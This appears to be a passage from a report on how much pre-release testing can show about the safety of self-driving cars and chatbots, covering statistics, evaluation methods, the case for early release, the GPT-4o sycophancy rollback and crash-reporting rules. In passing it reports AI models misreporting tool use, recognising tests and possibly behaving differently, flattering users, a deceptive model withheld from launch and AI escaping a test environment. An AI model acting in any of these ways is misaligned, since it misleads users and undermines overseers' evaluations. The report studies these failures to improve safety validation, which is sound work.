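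Jones and colleagues use a small set of test questions to forecast the risk from a larger one. They measure how likely each question is to produce the harmful behaviour, and track how the highest probability rises as they add questions. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

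### Changing software and unrepresentative testers

The rule of three assumes that all the trials involve the same product, under the conditions in which people will use it. Companies often change the product during testing, for good reasons. Suppose a carmaker drives 275 million miles without a death but updates the software nine times at equal intervals. The version it wants to release has driven only 27.5 million of those miles. Those miles alone show that the death rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate. The company can count the earlier miles only if it has grounds to believe that no update made the car more dangerous. It could freeze the software instead, but then it could not fix a fault without starting the count again.

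Testers may also differ from users. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative*, based on reported incidents, that developers test AI systems with a typical adult in mind and then release them to everyone. The people inside a company who try to break its chatbot are mostly adult technical professionals. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take as friendly conversation.

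If a test of 200,000 conversations includes 1,000 with teenagers and finds no harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at 1.5 per 100,000 overall but 3 per 1,000 for teenagers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, also applies the rule separately to age and sex groups. A test also shows less when the same testers are used repeatedly. If 2,000 people hold 100 conversations each, and the harm depends mainly on who is talking, the developer has closer to 2,000 trials than 200,000.

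### Harms that nobody measured

A large sample does not help a test find a harm that nobody is looking for. When researchers report that a drug caused no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for such effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

If a fault affects one conversation in 100, a sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, and a small team could read them all in a few days. But if nobody has thought to check for that fault, even 300 million conversations won't reveal it. OpenAI, for example, had no sycophancy evaluation before its GPT-4o update.

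*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes another case at OpenAI, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI was not yet tracking this new fault. In a later model, GPT-5.4, it occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 8,500 replies would very probably include a case. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that such an audit would have exposed the fault before release.

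A company can therefore fairly say that only wide use could have revealed a one-in-a-million fault, but not a one-in-a-hundred fault. Testing can still miss a common harm if it takes a long time to develop. Williams and Scurrell point out that emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so any number of short test conversations would miss it. AI agents have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small early error can grow over an agent's many steps into a damaging action, which a test of single answers would not show.

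### Simulation, test tracks and supervised driving

Since mileage alone can't settle the matter, carmakers also test particular situations. The logic is easiest to see by splitting up the overall rate of harm:

harm per mile = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises per mile × chance of harm when it does)

Ordinary driving slowly measures both how often a situation arises and how likely the car is to crash in it. On a test track, engineers can stage rare situations. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles. A car would have to drive about a billion miles on public roads to meet this situation 1,000 times, but engineers can stage it that often with a dummy. If the car never hits the dummy, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its chance of a collision each time, or 0.3 collisions per 100 million miles from this situation.

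That figure depends on the dummy moving like a child, the runs being independent, and someone knowing how often children run out. But 1,000 runs past the same van in the same light are hardly independent. Worst of all, a situation missing from the engineers' list adds nothing to the calculated total, however dangerous it is.

Simulation has the same weakness, though it makes the list of test situations much easier to extend. A computer can vary the child's speed, the rain and the position of the van millions of times overnight. But if the simulated cameras see more clearly in rain than real ones do, the real car will be more dangerous than the simulated one. Engineers can compare a simulation with recorded driving, but they have the fewest recordings of the rare situations where they most need that comparison.

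Supervised road testing puts the car in real traffic with a trained operator ready to take over. It can reveal situations nobody had listed, but the crash rate it produces reflects the combined performance of the car and an alert operator. To account for this, developers study each takeover afterwards to judge whether the car would have crashed on its own, as Kalra and Paddock describe. That judgement again relies partly on simulation, and there is little to study when the operator takes over early.

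Kalra and Paddock recommended such methods as additions to road testing, but expected uncertainty to remain even if a company used them all. They thought pilot studies might be essential before widespread use. A pilot that carries members of the public is a small early release. In 2017, RAND published a separate study of how long to wait.

### Red teaming and fixed evaluation sets

Red teaming is the deliberate search for failures in a chatbot. In an afternoon, testers can find a fault that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. Finding a fault proves that it exists but doesn't show how common it will be, because the testers chose their inputs to cause it. Finding nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and imagination. Google's testers had looked for failures in AI Overviews before users found the advice about rocks and glue.

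A fixed evaluation set gives each new model the same questions, so it is useful for comparing versions, but it covers only the harms that someone wrote questions about. Models can also often recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort evaluations from ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it can for some models, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

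### Safety cases

Each of these methods is partial, so a company needs a way to combine their results. Engineers in other fields use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A driverless taxi company might claim that its car is acceptably safe in one city in dry weather. It would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night and that the latest update did not worsen its braking, and attach test results to each. The carmaker described earlier could use such an argument to justify counting miles driven on older software.

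UL 4600, published in April 2020 by the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. It requires certain working documents, such as a log of hazards, and UL says an assessment under the standard mainly checks that the case is reasonably complete and well formed. Philip Koopman, an engineer who led its development, told Mobility Engineering, "We're not standardizing the product" (*Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). The standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, as UL points out, and does not cover road testing. An extract from the 2023 edition, published by GlobalSpec, describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

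A safety case makes it easier to find weak points in a company's reasoning. For example, a reviewer can see that the evidence on pedestrians at night comes from a simulation and ask how well the simulation matches real camera footage. But a safety case can look complete and still omit a hazard that neither the company nor the reviewer thought of.

### How well tests have predicted behaviour in use

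According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report warned that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured the size of this discrepancy. They took conversations between users and one ChatGPT model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader checked real conversations so the researchers could compare the forecast with what happened.

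They also compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard evaluations, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 and the standard evaluation in seven, which is about what chance would produce. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the standard evaluation in 16.

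The standard evaluation failed on six of the larger changes, three of which involved extremist content. No model produced such content in that evaluation, so the evaluation could not detect a change. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, and later reached 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

The simulation was less reliable at predicting how often a fault would occur. For GPT-5.4, it predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, but the real rate was 32.1. For the calculator fault, it predicted 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the real ChatGPT. They calculate that without those differences, every prediction would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

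Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The two models were similar in many respects, which made that assumption hard to improve on. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the assumption in eight. A company deciding whether to release a model most needs to know about changes like those.

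These are OpenAI's results for its own models. The researchers made their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The study excluded business customers and conversations with attached files. It also graded single replies, so it provides little evidence about harm that builds up over months. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those periods. A forecast that is accurate at first may therefore be wrong two months later.

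Outsiders can use the method too, with less accuracy. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they still correctly predicted about 64% of the time which of two models would do better. Their average error in predicting rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Simulation is still likely to miss very rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. The method also needs a record of how people used an earlier model, which a developer can usually get only by releasing one, so it could not have validated the first public chatbot. Williams and colleagues also caution that old conversations may be a poor guide to a model with substantially new abilities.

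## The argument that early release prevents more harm than it causes

Defenders of early release argue that testing cannot find every fault, because some appear only when large numbers of people use a product in ways its makers did not imagine. Developers improve the product by finding those faults, so a company that holds it back until it is nearly perfect may wait for decades, while people suffer harm that the product would have prevented. At a symposium in 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked about self-driving cars, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" More than 37,000 people died on US roads that year, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

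The last step of the argument is strongest for products that replace something dangerous. If safer cars are delayed, more people die in crashes, but people waiting for AI news summaries can still read the original headlines.

### RAND's estimate for self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra, who had co-written RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves tried to answer Rosekind's question in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared letting people buy highly automated cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

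*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly deaths with and without automated cars. The user supplies assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, and when and how widely people will adopt automated ones. The user also chooses how safe automated cars are at first, how they improve, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have. The model calculates deaths from these assumptions and does not predict adoption or improvement itself.

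RAND illustrates the results with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. Many buyers are sceptical, and the cars take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles travelled. The cars keep improving, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than the human drivers of 2017. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second scenario, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

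Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures for self-driving cars, comparing release when the cars are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are much safer. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of these futures, and in the long term it never saved fewer lives than waiting. In some futures, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where these lives come from. In any year,

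deaths prevented = deaths without the new cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are

Suppose that human drivers alone would cause 37,000 deaths a year for 50 years, and that adoption and safety rise linearly to the levels in RAND's two scenarios. The third and fourth rows change the safety assumptions.

| Policy and assumption | Deaths prevented in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release at 10% safer; cars become 90% safer over 15 years | 780,000 |
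| Wait 20 years; release at 90% safer | 400,000 |
| Release at 10% safer; cars never improve | 90,000 |
| Release at 10% more dangerous; cars become 90% safer over 15 years | 770,000 |

The first two totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed that travel would grow, but early release still saves nearly twice as many lives as waiting. Most of this benefit comes from later improvement and from starting the slow process of adoption 20 years sooner, and very little comes from the cars being 10% safer at the start. Even if the cars began 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause only about 30 extra deaths in the first 18 months before they began to save lives.

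That result depends on the cars improving after release, which weakens it as a reason to sell dangerous ones. Kalra and Groves had grounds to expect this improvement, since self-driving software learns from varied roads and weather, and small test fleets gather that experience slowly. But a company that doesn't know how dangerous its car is today has little basis for promising that it will be 90% safer in 15 years.

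Even the most permissive policy in Kalra and Groves's study requires a car to be safer than the average driver before it goes on sale. A company that had shown its car met this lenient standard would have completed its safety validation. The study therefore supports a lower standard over a higher one, but it does not support releasing a car before anyone knows whether it meets either.

Kalra and Paddock had calculated that it would take 11 billion test miles to show that a car is 20% safer. Showing that it is 10% safer would take even more. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra: "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". The article adds that the model leaves out hacking, which could make many cars dangerous at once.

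The average driver is a questionable safety standard for driverless cars, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A careful, sober driver could increase their own risk by switching to a driverless car only slightly safer than the average driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises another drawback, which is that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the standard requires rather than as safe as they can.

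RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Chatbots have no benchmark like the average driver's death rate, so OpenAI's case for releasing them depends more on learning. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argues there that if a developer kept such a system in the laboratory until it was finished, everyone would have to deal with it without practice. To avoid having only "one shot to get it right", OpenAI releases a series of less powerful systems and learns from each while mistakes do less harm, a policy known as iterative deployment.

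OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that even extensive testing cannot predict every way people will use or abuse a system. The company also argues that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. Releasing successive systems lets people find out what they like and dislike about them, and gives governments a chance to write rules before stronger systems arrive.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* links the policy to a belief about how AI develops. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to justify, and OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of systems and believes that developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It argues that in such a world "deployment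 aids rather than opposes safety".

The argument depends on each system being similar enough to the next for lessons from one to apply to the other. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A model that can work alone for days may fail in ways that no amount of experience with a question-answering chatbot would reveal.

The claim that society needs time to adapt to AI is a reason to release it in small steps, but not to release any particular system before its validation is complete. The steps also have to come slowly enough for people to respond. ChatGPT reached 500 million weekly users less than two and a half years after its launch, and few schools or legislatures can adapt at that speed.

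According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's account for subtly favouring a model's release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Safety validation instead puts the burden of proof on the company. The difference matters most when nobody has run a good test, because the lack of evidence then favours release unless the company has to prove safety.

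OpenAI sets limits on the policy. It says it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or confined settings, and that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift. It spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release and said later systems might need longer. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* rules out deploying superintelligent systems that nobody can reliably align and control.

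### When using a technology is worth more than waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how quickly society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. They assume that some industries cannot give up the technology once they have adopted it. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after the harm to learning became clear.

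In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. If the disaster does come, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Under these assumptions, the best outcome for society comes from spreading adoption over about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, the best period is almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

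Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. If the AI is harmful, wider adoption in the first period makes the planner more likely to find out before the second.

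This example uses invented values for his model. In each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1, but also does damage of 3 if the AI is harmful. The planner values the second period 0.9 times as much as the first. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | Nothing to learn from use | Use teaches, and adoption is reversible | Use teaches, but adoption is irreversible |
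|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the bottom row, full adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period, but it also reveals whether the AI is harmful. If the AI is harmful, the planner withdraws it. If it isn't, which has a 60% chance, society gets the benefit in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The trial is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34 overall. When adoption is irreversible, the planner cannot withdraw the AI from those who have already adopted it, and the trial is no longer worthwhile.

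"Reversible" here means only that people can stop using the AI. The harm done in the first period remains, and the calculation includes it as a loss.

Gans finds that if society could learn everything in a laboratory, learning would give no reason to adopt sooner, and could give a reason to wait if adoption were irreversible. Laboratory results are most useful for products that behave the same way outside, as many drugs and building materials do, and less useful when people change their behaviour in response. For example, a short trial might show that AI makes school assessment harder but miss the gains from personal tuition that emerge over years.

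Gans's model probably overstates the value of a wide release, because it makes the chance of discovering harm rise in direct proportion to adoption. By the rule of three, checking 300,000 conversations, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's use, would very probably reveal a fault that affects one in 100,000. Releasing the feature to everyone would then increase exposure to harm far more than it increased knowledge of it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that learning from use might justify experiments in a few industries. Both models assume a planner who counts everyone's losses, whereas a company may bear only some of them.

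### Consent, supervised testing and backlash

An unfinished self-driving car endangers pedestrians who, unlike its buyer, never chose to accept the risk. Defenders can reply that pedestrians don't approve each human driver either, that society lets teenagers drive before they are good at it, and that pedestrians face more danger if safer cars arrive late. But elected governments set the terms on which teenagers drive, and people broadly know the risk, so the reply is weak when a company decides alone to release a product whose risk is unknown. The people harmed by an early car are also not the people it saves decades later, so a favourable total does not settle whether the risk is fair. OpenAI writes that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development. People who can comment only after release have a say in the next version, but they have already been exposed to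 the risk of the current one.

A second dispute is whether improvement requires public release. In the simplified road calculation, if supervised testing could make cars 90% safer in five years, waiting would save about 800,000 lives, about the same as releasing them immediately. If testing took 15 years, waiting would save about 530,000 lives and immediate release about 780,000. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement was implausible without wide deployment.

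For chatbots, there is some evidence on the other side. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff used internally, with limits and monitoring, which revealed faults that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its safeguards and then restored limited access. The company presents this as support for iterative deployment. The case does support learning from use, but OpenAI learned these lessons without releasing the model as a public product.

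Internal use can still endanger outsiders. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) argues that advanced AI could do serious harm during development, for example by escaping its test environment. A check just before release would come too late for such a system.

Learning from users can also make a product worse. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small language model on its own correct solutions to planning puzzles. After five rounds it solved more than twice as many puzzles as at the start. They proved that selecting answers this way is a form of reinforcement learning with a reward that nobody has written down. When users do the selecting, by sharing the answers they like, that reward could work against safety training. The experiment shows that selection is powerful, but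 not that it causes harm, because a computer program rather than users checked the solutions. OpenAI's use of user ratings in training GPT‑4o is a closer example of the danger. A company can avoid some of this danger by using feedback to find faults without training the model to win approval.

Finally, an early disaster can delay the technology that early release was meant to speed up. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even of a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt". She therefore thought the right policy was probably between releasing cars that were just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. If a crash in 2021 had kept self-driving cars off the market until after 2040, RAND's early policy would have lost its advantage. But a backlash doesn't always stop a whole industry. Cruise withdrew its driverless taxis after a crash in 2023, while Waymo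 continued to expand.

### When the argument succeeds

The case for early release is convincing when most of the following conditions hold:

- The company has evidence that the product is no more dangerous than what people would otherwise use, for bystanders as well as customers. If nothing comparable exists, it has good reason to think that even a bad fault would do limited harm.
- The company has already run the tests that it could reasonably have thought of, and more supervised testing would find the remaining faults much more slowly than use would.
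- Somebody measures the harm once the product is in use, including harm that builds up slowly or affects a small group. Otherwise a wider release adds exposure without adding much knowledge.
- The company can withdraw or repair the product before a fault does serious damage, and people can go back to what they used before. An open-weight model fails this condition.
- The release starts no larger than it needs to be for learning, and grows only as the evidence improves.
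- Someone who answers to the public, and not only to the company's customers, has accepted the risk to bystanders.

How strictly to apply these conditions depends on how much harm a delay would cause. If a car would prevent thousands of deaths a year, regulators could reasonably accept more uncertainty about its rarest faults. Delaying Apple's news summaries would have done readers little harm, so Apple could have measured how often they produced false headlines before launch.

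## How faults are noticed after release

Defenders of early release say its main benefit is that companies learn from use. A company learns about a fault only if somebody notices the harm. Correcting the fault takes five steps: an event happens, someone records or reports it, someone connects it with the feature, someone judges it serious, and someone with authority acts. If any step fails, the fault stays in the product.

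Some cases of harm drop out at each step between the users and the person who could withdraw an update. Suppose a chatbot update harms 1,000 people. If 100 of them tell the company, and staff connect 50 of those reports with the update and judge 10 of the 50 to be serious, the person who could withdraw it hears of only 10 cases.

Apple's false alert about Luigi Mangione was easy to recognise because the error appeared on screen with the BBC's logo, which gave the BBC a strong reason to complain. The harm is harder to recognise when a chatbot slowly makes a lonely person more isolated, because there may never be a single event that anyone could report.

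### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

A staged rollout limits the damage a fault does while the company investigates. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each day, and one victim in 20 complains. The company starts investigating at the tenth complaint and takes three more days to remove the fault. If 100 million people have the new version, the tenth complaint arrives within half an hour, but the fault harms about 30,000 people before it is removed. If only 1% of them have it, the tenth complaint arrives after two days, and the fault harms about 500 people in all.

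In both cases it takes 200 victims to produce ten complaints. The slower rollout helps only after that, by keeping the number of new victims low during the investigation. It does little to limit harm that takes months to develop, because the company will probably have given everyone the new version before anyone complains.

A/B tests help link harm to a feature. The company assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a large difference between the two groups almost certainly comes from the new version. But the company learns only about the effects it measures, and it usually compares averages. If an update makes 99 users in 100 one point happier and the other user 50 points less happy, average satisfaction still rises by about half a point.

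A harm can even improve usage figures, such as time spent and return visits, because a person who becomes dependent on a chatbot uses it more. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who found the older model more personable quickly protested, according to Surge AI. Their attachment was not necessarily harmful, but a satisfaction score cannot show whether a product people enjoy is also hurting them.

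### Automated classifiers

Companies can also search for harm with classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as encouragement of self-harm. A classifier can find cases that nobody reported, including conversations the user enjoyed, but only if someone thought of the category in advance.

Rare harms are hard to find this way even with an accurate classifier. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 10 million conversations, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find each harmful one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mentions a related difficulty with emotional dependence, which the company found hard to measure partly because it seemed to be rare.

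### Complaints, researchers and the press

Users complain about a harm only if they notice it, blame the product for it and are able to report it. Some people harmed by a chatbot are grateful to it instead. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them better than any human had. The emails did not look like complaints, but The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes them as one of the first signs of trouble. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening".

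When a user dies, relatives may complain on their behalf if they find the conversations and see a connection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

Reporters can interview families and follow a case over months, which classifiers don't do. But reporters cannot see the company's records, and a list of cases doesn't show how often the harm occurs. Some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will have a crisis whatever it tells them, so each case needs evidence that the chatbot contributed. Outside researchers can test a released model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra, but they also lack records of how it responds to other users. To get a product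 withdrawn, either group has to persuade the company or a regulator.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it missed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update and recognised it within days. The fault came partly from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users usually give a thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but they can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

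An example with invented scores shows how that can happen. A user describes a reckless business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the frank reply if only the primary reward counts, but it favours the flattering one once thumbs feedback makes up more than 37.5% of the total weight.

Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed evaluation sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B test measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was partly testing the model for the same kind of approval it had trained the model to get. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a launch test for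 it.

According to OpenAI, the expert testers who thought the model "felt" slightly off were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. The warning sounds stronger in The New York Times's account. According to Slashdot's summary of that account, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, and OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

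OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It then watched usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

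The company therefore recognised the fault about two days after giving everyone the update. If it had spread the rollout evenly over two weeks, only about a quarter of users would have had the new version by that Sunday.

The update combines two of the four situations from the start of the report, a missing test and an overridden warning. OpenAI concludes that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, which is true in general, but this fault could have been found without wide use. Staff recognised it over a weekend, so it was probably common enough to find in a small sample of conversations, which the A/B test had already supplied.

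The puzzling emails arrived weeks before this update, so the update cannot have caused them, and rolling it back may not have removed their cause. The GPT-5 system card mentions that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. In its first statement about the episode, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback.

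The company did add sycophancy evaluations. In the one described in the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, the main GPT-5 model, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained that way may learn to avoid the flattery the grader detects and keep subtler kinds. The A/B figures also came from single replies, so they capture little of the harm that builds up slowly.

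Progress on emotional reliance was slower. In May 2025 OpenAI was researching the subject but had no launch test for it, and in August it was still developing its evaluations. It introduced a set of test conversations on emotional reliance with its 3 October update. OpenAI reports in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

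The company has a mixed record on blocking launches. It withheld the deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra, as its 2025 promise required, but released GPT-6.2 Astra even though that model was less open about obstacles. In the week of the rollback, experts warned Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

### The Standing General Order on crash reporting

OpenAI could choose what to publish about its update, but some companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States must by law report certain crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator. The requirement comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, and applies only to companies named in the order. There were 106 of them in March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The order covers driver assistance and automated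 driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which include driverless taxis.

Since June 2025, the deadlines have been as follows:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Five days |
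| Property damage only | No report | The 15th of the next month, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before impact. Tesla uses a five-second window for its own safety statistics, according to a letter from two senators to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30.

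The five-day deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, not from the day of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, and the company has to report even if it has not verified the claim. However, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, points out that a company can avoid this duty by not collecting crash data from its cars. It wants any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report crashes.

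### Crashes that the maker does not hear about

A carmaker can miss a crash even when its cars transmit data. In two fatal crashes in early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, a month after it happened, when the agency's investigators contacted the company.

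Eight seconds before the impact in San Antonio, the car alerted its driver to look at the road, and one of Ford's data programmes recorded the alert. But the programmes did not transmit whether an air bag had opened, so Ford could not use them to identify a crash. In Philadelphia, the car called the emergency services about two seconds after the collision, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. The police could not have found that out without Ford's help.

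Reports to NHTSA depend heavily on how much data each maker collects. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports about driver assistance, roughly 85% of the total, while nine other makers submitted fewer than ten each. About 74% of all reports came from data that vehicles sent automatically, and about 12% came from complaints and legal claims. In the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from nine major makers other than Tesla had lane centring. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap between Tesla and other makers, but the NTSB concluded that many crashes are probably missing from the database.

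So a maker that knows less about its cars appears safer. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify their makers automatically of any reportable crash. Automatic notification can still fail in the worst crashes, because the impact may destroy the equipment that sends the data.

### Crash counts without mileage

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one maker reports 2,000 crashes over 10 billion miles and another reports 20 over 50 million. The second maker has a hundredth of the reports but twice the crash rate, with 0.4 crashes per million miles compared with 0.2. If the second maker learns of only a quarter of its crashes, its true rate is 1.6 per million miles. A fair comparison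 would also have to account for the kinds of road.

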